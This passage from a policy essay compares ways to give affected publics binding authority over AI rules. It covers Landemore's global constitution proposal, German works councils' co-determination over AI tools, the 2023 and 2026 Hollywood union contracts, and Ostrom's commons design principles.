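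The first stage is technically feasible. According to Landemore, in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages how they used AI and what they hoped to do with it, all within a single week. No government has a comparable way to talk with so many people at once.

However, a large number of responses does not make them representative. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, while a hundred million volunteer chatbot users could be badly unrepresentative of everyone else. Landemore concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy for this reason. She points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion rather than starting again. This is a fair defence of an imperfect beginning, but women had to fight for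 a very long time to be included.

She also concedes that the models might distort the answers. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with people surveyed in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's, and some were more secular or individualist than those of any society. Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft and recording their disagreements. This would help outsiders check the result, although a few companies would still control all the models.

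The companies would have the most influence over the first stage, because they would run the interviews and provide the models that write the draft. If Landemore's fears about the pace of AI are right, this is also the only stage that would certainly happen in time. The later stages would give more control to the public and to governments. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly and guarantee that the companies do not end up owning the process, but the UN would first need a mandate and money from governments.

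Landemore models the influence of the finished text on that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the declaration directly, but campaigners and governments have appealed to it for decades. She calls this a way of being binding, though in a looser sense than a decision that a company must carry out. Anthropic drew on the declaration for the standard constitution in its 2023 experiment, which is some evidence that such a text can affect AI, but Anthropic was free to decide whether to use it and which parts to include.

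The comparison is less helpful on timing. The UN adopted the declaration in 1948, and the two treaties that turned much of it into law did not take effect until 1976. AI may transform society within a few years, so a plan for it can't rely on a process that took nearly three decades.

Landemore suggests some faster sources of pressure. Those who ignored the constitution or refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or favourable supplies of computing power and chips. These penalties could work against a single company, but they would be much harder to use if several leading companies ignored the same clause, because the joint research would depend on them and they would be among the chipmakers' largest customers.

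A constitution that Anthropic and OpenAI could not rewrite would help people hold them to account, much as international human rights law helps Meta's Oversight Board. But the Board can use that law to overrule Meta only on individual posts, because Meta has promised to obey the Board only on those.

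## Workers with a legal say over AI in the workplace

The people Anthropic and OpenAI consulted could not reject the rules the companies finally wrote. Many German employees have more power over the AI systems at their workplace, because their employer needs the agreement of a body they elect before it can introduce a system that could monitor them. Hollywood writers and actors won enforceable limits on the use of AI by going on strike. In both cases, workers have power over the rules for deploying AI, and people outside the company can enforce those rules.

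### What a German employer can't do alone

A works council is a body that employees elect to represent them in dealings with their employer. Its powers come from Germany's Works Constitution Act. In the English text published by the Federal Ministry of Justice, section 87(1) no. 6 gives the council a right of co-determination over "the introduction and use of technical devices designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. This means the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use such devices.

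Germany's Federal Labour Court interprets this right broadly. According to Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?*, a device only has to be suitable for monitoring, whether or not the employer intends to monitor anyone. Ius Laboris notes that courts have applied the right to an Outlook calendar, an Excel spreadsheet and a company's Facebook page. An AI tool that records each employee's questions would easily qualify. CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* advises that the right regularly applies when an employer introduces an AI system or adds AI to existing software, and gives Microsoft's Copilot assistant as a prominent example.

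The right therefore depends much more on whether a system can collect data about individuals than on how deeply it changes their work. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) lists more than a dozen rights that an AI project may trigger, which vary widely in strength.

| What the employer plans | What the works council can do | Who decides if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
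| A system that could monitor individual employees | Withhold its agreement | A conciliation committee |
| Guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss, including those an AI tool applies | Withhold its approval | A conciliation committee |
| New working procedures that use AI | Receive information and give its views | The employer |
| A major reorganisation because of AI | Negotiate over the plan and insist on compensation for employees | The employer on the plan, a conciliation committee on the compensation |

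A works council can thus delay software that records how quickly employees answer emails, but it may have no veto over a decision to close their department and have AI do the work.

The right is also mainly defensive. If the employer decides to record working hours electronically, the council has a say in how, but it can't make the employer introduce such a system. It can suggest other ways to change the work or protect jobs, but the employer only has to discuss these suggestions and explain any refusal. Employees have some control over the council's agenda, since it must discuss a proposal within two months if 5% of them support it.

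If an employer goes ahead without agreement, a labour court can stop the rollout or suspend a system already in use until the employer has completed the process, according to Covington. A court may also find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system. A works council's right also covers systems that the employer installed before the council existed, if the council claims it. Meta's Oversight Board seems to have no comparable backing from the courts.

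### How a conciliation committee breaks a deadlock

Suppose a call centre wants an AI tool that transcribes calls, summarises them and scores each employee's tone. The works council accepts the summaries but not the scores, and talks fail. Either side can then take the dispute to a conciliation committee, which works as follows:

1. Each side appoints the same number of members, and the two sides agree on an independent chair. If they can't agree, the labour court appoints one.
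2. The committee hears the arguments and votes without the chair.
3. If the vote is tied, the members discuss the matter again and the chair joins the second vote.
4. The committee's decision takes the place of an agreement. Either side has two weeks to challenge it in the labour court on the ground that the committee exceeded its powers.

With three members on each side, the first vote might be 3–3 and the second 4–3, with the chair casting the deciding vote. Neither side can block a decision by staying away, because the chair and the members who attend can decide without it. The employer pays for the whole procedure.

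The committee could ban the scores, allow them only for training new staff, or approve the tool as it is, so the works council does not have an absolute veto. But the employer can't overrule the council at will, which makes the council's authority binding even though it shares the decision. On Arnstein's ladder, this arrangement would be a partnership.

The Act forbids the works council to organise a strike against the employer. The council's power comes from a statute and the labour courts, much as the power of Washington's tribes comes from treaties and a federal court. Since 2021 the Act has treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess the use of AI, so the council does not have to prove that it needs one. The employer must pay for the expert.

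### What an agreement on an AI tool does

vbw's *Muster Betriebsvereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI* (2026) is a template for a works agreement on AI from a Bavarian employers' association. It takes its definition of AI from the EU's AI Act, so it covers systems that produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It applies to all employees except senior executives, and the parties choose whether it covers one workplace, a company or a whole group. Its rules on introducing a new system start with the employer informing the works council.

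Employers wrote this template, and a union would probably want stricter terms. IG Metall Baden-Württemberg, a regional branch of Germany's metalworkers' union, published an interview with advice to rule out monitoring of performance and behaviour "from the very beginning". In the call centre, an agreement might permit the summaries, require the employer to switch off the scores, and limit who can open the transcripts.

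The Act makes a signed agreement hard to evade. The agreement applies directly to every employee it covers, and employees can't sign away the rights it grants, even under pressure from a manager, unless the works council consents. The employer can normally end the agreement with three months' notice. But on matters that a conciliation committee could decide, such as monitoring, the old terms continue to apply until the parties make a new agreement, so the call centre could not turn on the scores just by giving notice and waiting three months.

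The employees' protection therefore doesn't depend on the employer's continued support, as many fisheries arrangements depended on the government's.

### ChatGPT on private accounts

A works council in Hamburg tested the limits of these rights in January 2024. The employer, a global manufacturer of medical technology, had allowed staff to use ChatGPT and similar tools at work. Use was voluntary, through private accounts that employees paid for themselves, and the company published guidelines on its intranet (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024). The council asked the Hamburg Labour Court for a temporary injunction to prohibit the use of these tools and make the company take the guidelines down.

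The court refused on 16 January. According to Bird & Bird, the court saw no violation because employees used the tool voluntarily and only through a web browser, and it found no risk of surveillance. Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council* explains that the court also rejected the council's claims under two other parts of section 87, on employees' conduct and on health and safety.

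The ruling makes sense if the purpose of the right is to protect employees from being watched. The accounts belonged to the employees, so the company presumably couldn't see what they typed. If the company had bought the accounts and could check who used them, the council's case would have been much stronger, even though the model and the work would have been the same.

But employees may care about more than surveillance. A colleague who uses ChatGPT might work faster and raise what managers expect of everyone, and the Hamburg arrangement also left employees to pay for their own tools. A works council's right over monitoring gives it no power over these effects. The Hamburg decision came from a lower court in urgent proceedings, so other courts can disagree, and Covington still advises employers to expect co-determination over clear rules on how staff use AI. No higher court seems to have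 settled the question since.

In the most relevant recent decision, on 28 January 2026, the Federal Labour Court ruled on who can have a works council in platform work, which companies organise mainly through an app. Workers in a particular area can elect their own council only if the area counts as an establishment or an independent part of one, according to the court's announcement, quoted in Benecke (2026). A city's delivery riders may fail that test if their shifts and routes come from an app run elsewhere. Riders are among the workers whom software manages most directly, so the ruling could make the right hardest to use locally for the workers it would help most.

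### What writers and actors won by striking in 2023

No law required Hollywood studios to agree on AI rules with their writers. The writers' contract expired at the start of May 2023, and they went on strike. They reached a tentative deal after 146 days, according to the Authors Guild (2023). McGuireWoods lists the three AI demands made by their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA). The WGA's guide for members, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the results.

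| Demand | Result |
|---|---|
| AI can't write or rewrite scripts | Studios may generate text, but it does not count as literary material |
| AI text can't serve as source material | Agreed for AI text that nobody has published or used before |
| Studios can't train AI on writers' work | No ban, but the WGA may still argue that the contract or the law forbids it |

The first two results remove a financial incentive. Without them, a studio could generate a poor screenplay with AI, hire a writer to fix it, and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite. Under the contract, that writer counts as the first writer. The studio can still use AI, but not to cut the writer's pay or credit in this way.

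A studio also can't require a writer to use AI, and it must tell writers if material it gives them contains AI-generated text. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees.

Actors were more worried about digital replicas, which are AI copies of a particular performer's voice or likeness. The contract that followed their own strike required studios to get a performer's informed consent and pay for making and using a replica. According to the summary of gains published by their union, SAG-AFTRA, performers can also refuse to let a producer use their name and features to prompt a generative AI system. Members approved the contract with 78% of the vote.

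These promises are in contracts that the unions can enforce. If a union thinks a studio has broken one, it can file a grievance (a formal complaint under the contract). If the two sides don't settle, an arbitrator can decide. The writers' agreement has separate articles on grievances and arbitration, and panels of arbitrators hear claims in Los Angeles and New York. According to the WGA's summary of the new contract, the parties removed four arbitrators from the Los Angeles panel in 2026 and added five.

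Arbitration only helps if somebody notices the violation. A writer may not be able to tell that a studio executive's notes came from a chatbot, and has to rely on the studio to comply with its duty to disclose. The WGA asks members to report any AI they encounter on a job, which is sensible, but they will probably fail to notice much of it.

### The 2026 contracts

The unions and studios negotiated again in 2026, this time without a strike. The writers kept everything from 2023 and gained one new protection. A studio that licenses their work to train a commercial AI system must notify the guild in writing, and the guild can ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The studio does not have to pay or change its plans, so the writers have gained information and advisory input on licensing.

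The negotiators had other priorities. WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* says they accepted a four-year contract, instead of the usual three, to get the money they needed for the health fund. The deal should bring the fund at least $321 million more, including $280 million in new contributions from the companies. This may well have been the right choice for writers, but it shows a weakness of relying on bargaining strength. A union has to use the same bargaining strength for AI, wages and health insurance, while a works council can use its right over monitoring without giving anything up in the next pay round.

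The actors concentrated on synthetic performers, which AI generates without copying any one person. SAG-AFTRA had planned to ask that a studio using one pay into a fund what it would have paid a human actor, so the studio would save nothing on the actor's fee. People called this the "Tilly Tax" after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that two studio sources said the proposal was a nonstarter because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

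The two sides agreed on a procedure instead. A producer who wants a synthetic performer in a human role has to notify the union, bargain with it, and show that the synthetic would bring "significant additional value" to the production compared with both a human actor and a digital replica of one. The actor would have to consent to the replica and be paid for it. If the producer and the union can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages, which may exceed what a human actor would have earned.

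This gives the union much more than a right to be consulted, but it has gaps. The contract does not define "significant additional value". According to the union's statement, quoted in Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026), producers merely "do not intend" to use synthetics without such value. The remedy TheWrap describes is money, so a studio that badly wanted a synthetic star might use one anyway and pay, whereas a German labour court can order an employer to switch a system off.

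Another new clause bars studios from using a digital replica to replace a performer during a strike, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. Strikes, the unions' main source of power, work by stopping production, so actors would soon have little to bargain with if their replicas could carry on filming. The WGA's summary lists no equivalent clause for writers.

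The directors' union also won more authority for directors over AI-generated footage, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*.

More than 91% of the actors who voted approved the deal, on a turnout of 19.25%, as TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reported. Facebook once treated its users' votes as binding only if turnout exceeded 30%, and under that rule the actors' vote would have been advisory. Low turnout matters less here because elected representatives had negotiated the contract, and members who disliked it could vote for another strike.

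AP reported that the vote ruled out a repeat of the 2023 strikes. The writers' contract runs until May 2030. AI is likely to change a lot before then, and in the meantime the unions will mostly have to rely on arbitration, meetings and the clauses they already have.

### Delay and cost

German employers object that co-determination takes too long and sometimes goes too far, according to *Arbeitgeber*, a September 2026 dpa report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung. *Arbeitgeber* (dpa-AFX, 2026) adds that they want to limit and speed up works councils' involvement in certain cases so they can act more freely in a crisis or reorganisation. Some of this is hard to dispute. Covington, which advises employers, says conciliation often delays AI projects substantially. The employer also pays for the conciliation committee and the council's expert, which may cost a small company more than the software.

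Südwesttextil's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper by a textile employers' association, points out that many rules already govern AI at work. But data protection rules only determine which AI systems an employer may lawfully use, without giving employees a say in which of those systems they will have to work with.

The union IG Metall replies that works councils protect employees' health and rights and should become stronger, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *IG Metall*. This is a good reason to keep the right, but it doesn't answer the complaint about time. Most of the delay comes from the procedure, which the parties can improve without weakening the right. The Act already lets them set up a standing conciliation committee, so they need not argue over a chair for each new dispute. They can also agree on general rules for all AI systems once and then check each new tool against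 them. IG Metall's *Künstliche Intelligenz* is a guide to such framework agreements, and Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026) sets out the main elements of an AI agreement for companies from the industry's perspective.

A deadline for the committee would also help, but a short one favours whoever already understands the system, usually the employer. It would be fair only if the works council got the technical documents well before the time limit began to run.

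The German government's reform programme of 2 July 2026 contains 34 measures, several of which would make employment law more flexible, according to Orrick's *German Government Reform Package* (2026). The government wants to let employers introduce AI more easily and quickly while respecting co-determination, and it expects employers' associations and unions to work out proposals. By December the two sides had agreed on a joint position on AI's economic opportunities but not on the role of co-determination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

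Employers cannot revoke the works councils' right, but parliament can narrow it. The right is more secure than the Oversight Board's funding but less secure than a treaty that a court has upheld for fifty years.

### Whether these powers change how employers use AI

No study seems to have measured whether works councils or the Hollywood clauses change how employers use AI or only delay its use. DGB's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), a newsletter from Germany's trade union federation, says reliable studies of AI's effects on employees and workplaces are scarce, even though the federation would have every reason to publicise a favourable result.

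A useful study would follow the same product in many workplaces, some with a works council and some without, matched by size and other features. It would record when each employer introduced the product, whether the employer switched off the monitoring functions, and whether it later switched them back on. Counting signed agreements would not be enough, as the thousands of forest councils in Uttarakhand show.

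The contracts provide some indirect evidence that a legal say can change how companies use AI. The writers' clauses changed what a studio gains from generating a first draft, which should affect its decisions even if no case reaches an arbitrator. For actors, delay is part of the protection. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, expects bargaining and arbitration over a synthetic performer to take about a month, and a producer who has booked a studio and a crew may well decide to hire a human instead. But delay discourages good uses of AI as well as bad ones, and Crabtree-Ireland's view is a prediction from someone who negotiated the deal.

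The Hamburg case suggests that an employer can avoid co-determination by letting employees use AI through their private accounts. This prevents the company from monitoring them, as the right is meant to do, but it also gives the company less control over where its confidential information goes.

### Who has no say

Works councils represent employees. In the call centre, the AI tool would analyse callers' voices as closely as employees', but callers can't vote for the council. The Act requires the conciliation committee to consider the interests of the business and its employees, but doesn't mention customers. An agreement could easily protect employees from being scored and still let the tool score callers.

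Job applicants are in a slightly better position, because the works council must approve recruitment guidelines, including those that an AI tool applies. But current employees elect the council. They might want the employer to favour internal candidates or their own relatives, and a rejected applicant has no vote. Audiences had no part in negotiating Hollywood's contracts either, though they may care a good deal whether the people on screen are real.

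These rights also bind only the employer. A works council can restrict what its company does with a model, but the developer that trained the model isn't a party to the agreement and doesn't have to change anything. The writers ran into this limit in 2023, when they asked for a ban on training and got only the right to contest it later. Even a full ban would have bound only the studios, not an AI company that had copied the scripts from elsewhere. The WGA has since turned to the courts and legislators. In October 2026, for instance, it joined briefs supporting The New York Times in its copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI.

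A single works council also has little influence over a product that thousands of companies use. Klengel (2026), in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*, argues that works councils do their best to reduce the risks for their own workforce, but that standards covering many companies will be essential. Klengel directs a labour law institute at a union-linked foundation, so this is not an employer's argument for weaker councils. If a hundred councils each have to find the same monitoring function and negotiate to switch it off, the well-organised ones will probably succeed and many of the others won't. A rule on the developer could settle the matter for every workplace, including those without a council.

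## What the cases share and which conditions they point to

A German works council can hold up a tool that would monitor employees, but the people OpenAI surveyed could not make the company change its Model Spec. Asking the same five questions about every arrangement helps explain the difference.

| Case | Who sets the agenda? | Who can veto? | Who can revoke the power? | Who enforces decisions? | Who counts as affected? |
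|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salmon in Washington State | The tribes and the state | Either side can refuse a deal and go to court | Congress, but not the state | A federal court | Tribes whose treaty rights the court recognises |
| Works councils in Germany | Mostly the employer | The council, on monitoring, unless a conciliation committee decides otherwise | Parliament, but not the employer | Labour courts | Employees, but not customers |
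| Hollywood contracts | Unions and studios, every few years | Performers, over replicas of themselves | Neither side alone before the contract expires | Arbitrators | Writers and actors, but not audiences |
| Indigenous territories in Brazil | The community, on its own land | The community, over most outside use of the land | Possession is permanent once the president signs the decree | Federal agencies | The people of the territory |
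| Small-scale fisheries | Varies | Often officials, who must endorse decisions | Often the government or a funder, by withdrawing support | Rarely anyone outside | Fishers, sometimes with other residents |
| Joint forest management in Tanzania | The government | The government, by not signing | The government, which has signed few agreements | Nobody outside, in practice | Villages that officials choose |
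| Forest councils in Uttarakhand | Councils on daily use, officials on much else | Forest and revenue officials | The state government, by rewriting the rules | Officials, or courts that councils rarely use | Villagers, though custom often excludes daughters |
| Meta's Oversight Board | The Board on posts, Meta on policy | The Board on posts, Meta on policy | Meta, by ending its funding | Nobody outside, apart from public pressure | Users who appeal |
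| Facebook's user votes | Facebook, though 7,000 comments forced a vote | Facebook, unless 30% of users voted | Facebook | Nobody outside | Active users |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's consultations | The company | The company | The company gave none away | Nobody outside | People the organisers recruited |

The columns on revocation and enforcement separate the cases best. In Washington, Germany and Hollywood, the stronger party can't take the power back at will, and someone outside the arrangement can make that party comply. Brazil fits this pattern less well, because the federal government both grants the right and has to defend it. Where the stronger party could revoke the power, it often did. Facebook abolished its votes, and Uttarakhand's government rewrote the councils' rules.

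Control of the agenda seems to matter less. Works councils mostly react to what employers propose, but their veto is binding. The Oversight Board could lose its funding after 2028 even though it chooses its own cases.

The last column shows that every group with firm authority is fairly narrow, and that someone could have listed its members before the dispute began. None of these arrangements gives firm authority to a public as large and scattered as the people a chatbot affects.

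Ten contrasting cases can't show how often any of this happens, and the groups that won firm rights may simply have been better organised.

### Ostrom's design principles

Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share a pasture will ruin it, because each herder gains from adding an animal while everyone bears the damage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel prize in economics for work showing that communities often avoid this.

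In her Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, Ostrom recalls that she first hoped to find the particular rules that made communities succeed. Her team found 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what they could do with it, and none worked everywhere. She looked instead for broader features that long-lived systems shared and failed ones lacked. She published eight of these "design principles" in 1990.

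Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the eight principles on 77 cases from other researchers' work. They split three of the principles in two, making eleven. The table shows how often communities managed their resource successfully with and without each feature. The totals vary because many cases lacked information on some features.

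| Feature | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Most affected people can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors check the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
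| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties that rise with the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Government does not challenge users' right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Several layers of organisation | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Monitors who answer to the users have the strongest support. Government recognition has some of the weakest, which seems odd given how much revocation mattered in the comparison.

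One reason is that Cox and his co-authors measured whether a community looked after its resource, not whether it kept its power. A government also counts as recognizing a forest council if it leaves the council alone this year, even if it could rewrite the council's rules next year. The design principles are therefore better evidence about how communities use authority well than about how they stop someone stronger from taking it.

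These are also correlations, and some may have cause and effect reversed. Cox and colleagues cite an Indian study in which forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when their forests were deteriorating. They also report critics' concern that powerful locals or officials can control rule-making even when others formally participate.

### What Seid-Green's matrix adds

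The sixteen variables in *Defining Co-management* (Seid-Green 2014), a master's thesis on fisheries, offer a way to check whether the five questions miss anything. Seid-Green scores an arrangement as weak, medium or strong on each variable, from who invites the participants to who settles disputes. An arrangement that scores weak on most of them is only a consultation, whatever it is called. In one test, the scores supported a researcher's doubts that a working group of lobster fishers in Nova Scotia really shared in management.

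OpenAI's 2025 survey would score weak on at least ten of the sixteen. The company started and paid for the process, controlled it through to the final text, and created no continuing body for participants to oversee what happened next.

Several of the variables deserve more attention than they get in the five questions. These include who pays for the process, who produces the information, who picks the representatives, whether the group helps carry out the decision, and whether it takes part in negotiations about outside threats, such as dams that block salmon.

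But the matrix has gaps too. Seid-Green largely takes national law as given and describes an arrangement at one moment, so no variable covers who could abolish it. Arrangements score highest on settling disputes when they do so internally, which leaves out the federal court that made Washington's tribes hard to ignore. Seid-Green also built the matrix for individual North American fisheries and did not test how much each variable should count.

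The comparison, the design principles and the matrix together suggest seven conditions for lasting authority.

### Rights, enforcers and rules

A group needs a right that the stronger party cannot revoke alone. Washington State resisted the tribes' role for years but could not end it, because only Congress had that power. The Oversight Board is a partial exception, since Meta could let it close but has apparently obeyed its rulings on posts since 2020. Concern for its reputation can evidently hold a company to a promise for some time, at least when the promise is easy to keep. The right does not have to be permanent, because if nobody could change a badly designed public body, everyone would be stuck with it.

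The group also needs an outside enforcer. German labour courts can stop an employer from introducing a system without the works council's agreement, which supports this condition. Irrigation systems in Nepal seem to count against it, because farmers who run their own canals appoint monitors and punish rule-breakers themselves. Ostrom reports that these farmers grow more rice, share water more fairly and maintain their canals better than government-run systems do, a finding that held up in a database of 229 systems.

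Outside enforcement can even backfire. In an experiment in Colombia, villagers played a game about harvesting from a shared forest. People in five villages could discuss what to do, while those in five others faced an official limit with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. Those under the limit took more from the forest than those who could talk.

But the Nepali and Colombian findings, like much of the fisheries evidence on enforcement, are about users breaking rules and don't show how to make a government keep its word.

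The third condition is power over rules, not only over single decisions. The Oversight Board's limits support this condition, since the board could restore individual posts but could not delay Meta's policy overhaul of January 2025. The Hollywood actors' contract is partial evidence against it, because a performer's right to refuse a particular replica is valuable even though it covers a single decision. However, performers have that right only because their union first won a general rule requiring consent.

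Ostrom's laboratory experiments give some evidence that rule-making itself helps communities succeed, rather than successful communities simply being the ones that get to make rules. Participants could put tokens into a shared resource that paid everyone less if they overused it. When they couldn't communicate, they overused it even more than standard theory predicted. Groups that could talk and chose to adopt their own system of fines earned about 90% of the best possible return, even after paying the fines. However, those groups may have been more cooperative to begin with, and laboratory results may not carry over to real shared resources such as forests.

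Ostrom and Edella Schlager also distinguished five rights that people can hold over a resource: to enter it, take things from it, manage it, exclude others, and sell or lease any of these rights. ChatGPT's users have something like the first two, because they can open the service and get answers from it. OpenAI keeps the other three, and would still keep them if it consulted users every month.

### Experts, money and facts

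Washington's tribes could challenge the state's forecasts because they employed their own biologists. This supports giving a public its own experts and money, but Chile's shellfish fisheries show the limits of this approach. *Small-Scale Fisheries*, a Stanford student report by Lee Hing, Lin and colleagues (2024), describes how fishing associations there can get exclusive rights to more than 500 stretches of seabed. To apply, an association must hire scientists, study the area and write a management plan.

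The fishers therefore have expert help and secure rights, which since 2013 have continued indefinitely as long as they follow the regulations. But a government official decides whether to approve the plan, and the state sets the annual catch limit, usually at 15% to 25% of the stock. Lee Hing and colleagues conclude that exclusive rights are not enough without a formal role in decisions. Expertise also seems insufficient without such a role, because it can help a group make a better case while an authority still makes the decision.

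Money can also come with conditions that undo its benefits. The villagers of Pakhi got a large forestry budget and lost control of their forest. A public body that relied on a developer for its entire budget could end up in a similar position.

Access to the facts is a separate condition, because even good experts can do little without data. Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal that support this condition. In Jylachitti, the forest's users hired and paid two guards and supervised how they controlled logging. In Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards and the users did not supervise them. By the end of the study, people were starting to take too much wood there. This is only one pair of forests, but it fits the strong overall result for monitors who answer to users.

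Anthropic's and OpenAI's consultations strain this condition, because both companies were fairly open about their methods and data but still made the final decisions.

### Members and factions

The example of works councils supports the case for clear membership. German law defines who can vote before any dispute arises, so an employer can't pick a friendlier electorate once it knows what it wants to introduce.

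Herders in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, are a difficult case for the condition. Their groups' grazing lands overlap, and they manage some zones together and negotiate access to others as needed. Critics of Ostrom's principles use such examples to argue that rigid boundaries can be harmful. But most want flexible boundaries rather than none, and the herders have ways to settle who may graze where. For AI, this suggests that the membership could change from rule to rule, provided the developer doesn't choose it each time.

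The last condition is protection against domination from within the group. In Pakhi, the women who had managed the forest for years lost it partly because the legal right belonged to a council that men controlled. Washington's salmon fishery fits this condition less well, because the tribes' joint authority has lasted for half a century even though the tribes near the ocean have an advantage over the others.

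Authority can probably last even if a group shares it unfairly, but a council that ignores half its village does very little to protect that half from domination.

### Where the analogy with natural resources breaks down

In most of Ostrom's cases, the people who could overuse a resource would also suffer if it collapsed, so they had a reason to restrain themselves. AI differs because one person's conversation with a chatbot doesn't use up the answers available to others, and the developer may lose nothing from a harmful rule.

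Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people can treat AI as a commons even though copying a dataset doesn't diminish it, because the work of hosting, documenting and maintaining the dataset is scarce. The argument is convincing for a cooperative that trains and runs its own model. It applies less well to the specification of a company's model, where the public's task is to restrain the company.

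Garrido-Merchán distinguishes a commons, where most of the people affected can help change the rules, from a firm, where owners set them, and a regulator, where statutes set them. By that test, OpenAI and Anthropic are firms, although they take advice.

The principles for rationing a resource, such as matching the harvest to local conditions, therefore apply little to a model specification. The principles for monitoring, making rules and settling disputes are more relevant. The salmon fishery and the German workplace are better guides than a self-governing village, because in both, one group restrains another that would rather act alone.

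Scale is another difference. Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, examined how far Ostrom's principles apply to problems such as climate change. A local commons typically has tens to a few thousand users, who share a culture and bear most of the damage they cause. A global one has millions or billions, and much of the damage falls on people in other countries or later generations.

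Stern concluded that drawing boundaries around the users makes little sense for a global resource, but that most of the other principles still apply with some changes. In Stern's version, the range of "interested and affected parties" should help make the rules, rather than most users. Monitors should be independent of the main users and answer to everyone affected. Governments should supply knowledge and resources, because permission to organise is not enough. The reasoning is careful but has much less evidence behind it than Ostrom's original list, because there are few successful global commons to study.

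The public affected by an AI system is also hard to define. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* reports that the US military was still using Claude to help identify targets when it struck Iran in March 2026. People near those targets had a great deal at stake in how the model behaved, but they would not be on a list of its users. Members of a worldwide public would also disagree about what they wanted. Landemore expects many people in Western countries to emphasise individual privacy, while data sovereignty and economic development may matter more in Africa and India.

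AI should be easier to govern than the climate in one respect. According to a research agenda published by Lawfare, a small number of people control the leading models that billions use. An inspector would have to visit a handful of companies rather than every household with a car. This advantage shrinks when a developer releases a model that anyone can download and alter.

Speed also matters, because OpenAI revised its Spec twice within about ten weeks in 2026, and a panel that met once a year would often be debating an old version. The salmon managers coped with short fishing seasons by having someone available to chair a dispute at a day's notice. German agreements on monitoring add another safeguard by keeping the old terms in force until the two sides agree on new ones. For AI, such a rule would need an exception for emergencies, since a developer that finds its model helping people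 make weapons can't wait for a meeting.

One benefit of fast change is that it makes learning from experience easier. Stern considers such learning barely feasible for a global resource such as the climate, since there is only one and it responds slowly. Outsiders with access to an AI model could test it thousands of times a day, and could find out whether a new rule had worked much sooner than a forest council could tell whether its trees had recovered.

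### What could replace the villagers' leverage

Governments need fishers and villagers to cooperate. A limit on firewood fails if everyone ignores it, and guarding a forest without the villagers' help is expensive. An AI developer, however, can retrain its model without help from the people the model affects.

Ovadya and colleagues see a stronger moral case for handing over a decision when it burdens outsiders who can't easily opt out. Those outsiders usually also have the least leverage. For example, a tenant whose landlord screens applications with a model can't cancel a subscription the way a dissatisfied customer can.

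This difference is serious, but it may matter less than it appears. Uttarakhand's government needed the villagers and weakened their councils anyway. The tribes, the works councils and the communities in Brazil got their firmest protection from treaties, statutes or a constitution, and only the Hollywood unions relied mainly on withholding their cooperation. A legal right could therefore do much to protect affected publics' authority over AI, though somebody would first have to persuade a legislature or a developer to grant it.

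Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a political economist who has worked on oversight at Meta, argues that lasting limits on power have to be self-enforcing. After 1688, for example, English monarchs needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of loans, so they had a reason to keep their commitments. Anthropic, by contrast, writes its own constitution, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it at will.

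The essay suggests an outside board of five to seven members. A vote of the board or a petition from employees could delay a deployment by 90 days. Employees are a promising source of leverage because developers need them, but they aren't the affected public and many own shares in the company. They might also lose that leverage if AI took over more of their work. To avoid falling behind competitors, a developer could promise to accept outside review once its main rivals did the same.

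Government contracts are another possible substitute. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes that a council of randomly selected citizens choose a small set of model constitutions. A developer would have to adopt one of them to win federal contracts. This would give a representative group some control over something developers want, and the group would choose rules rather than make single decisions.

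The condition would work only as long as the government could stop using the model. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the military kept using Claude after a government-wide ban because the model was too embedded in classified systems to remove. A buyer in that position can't credibly threaten to stop buying. The government could also drop the condition whenever it disliked the council's choice, so the council would need its own protection against revocation.

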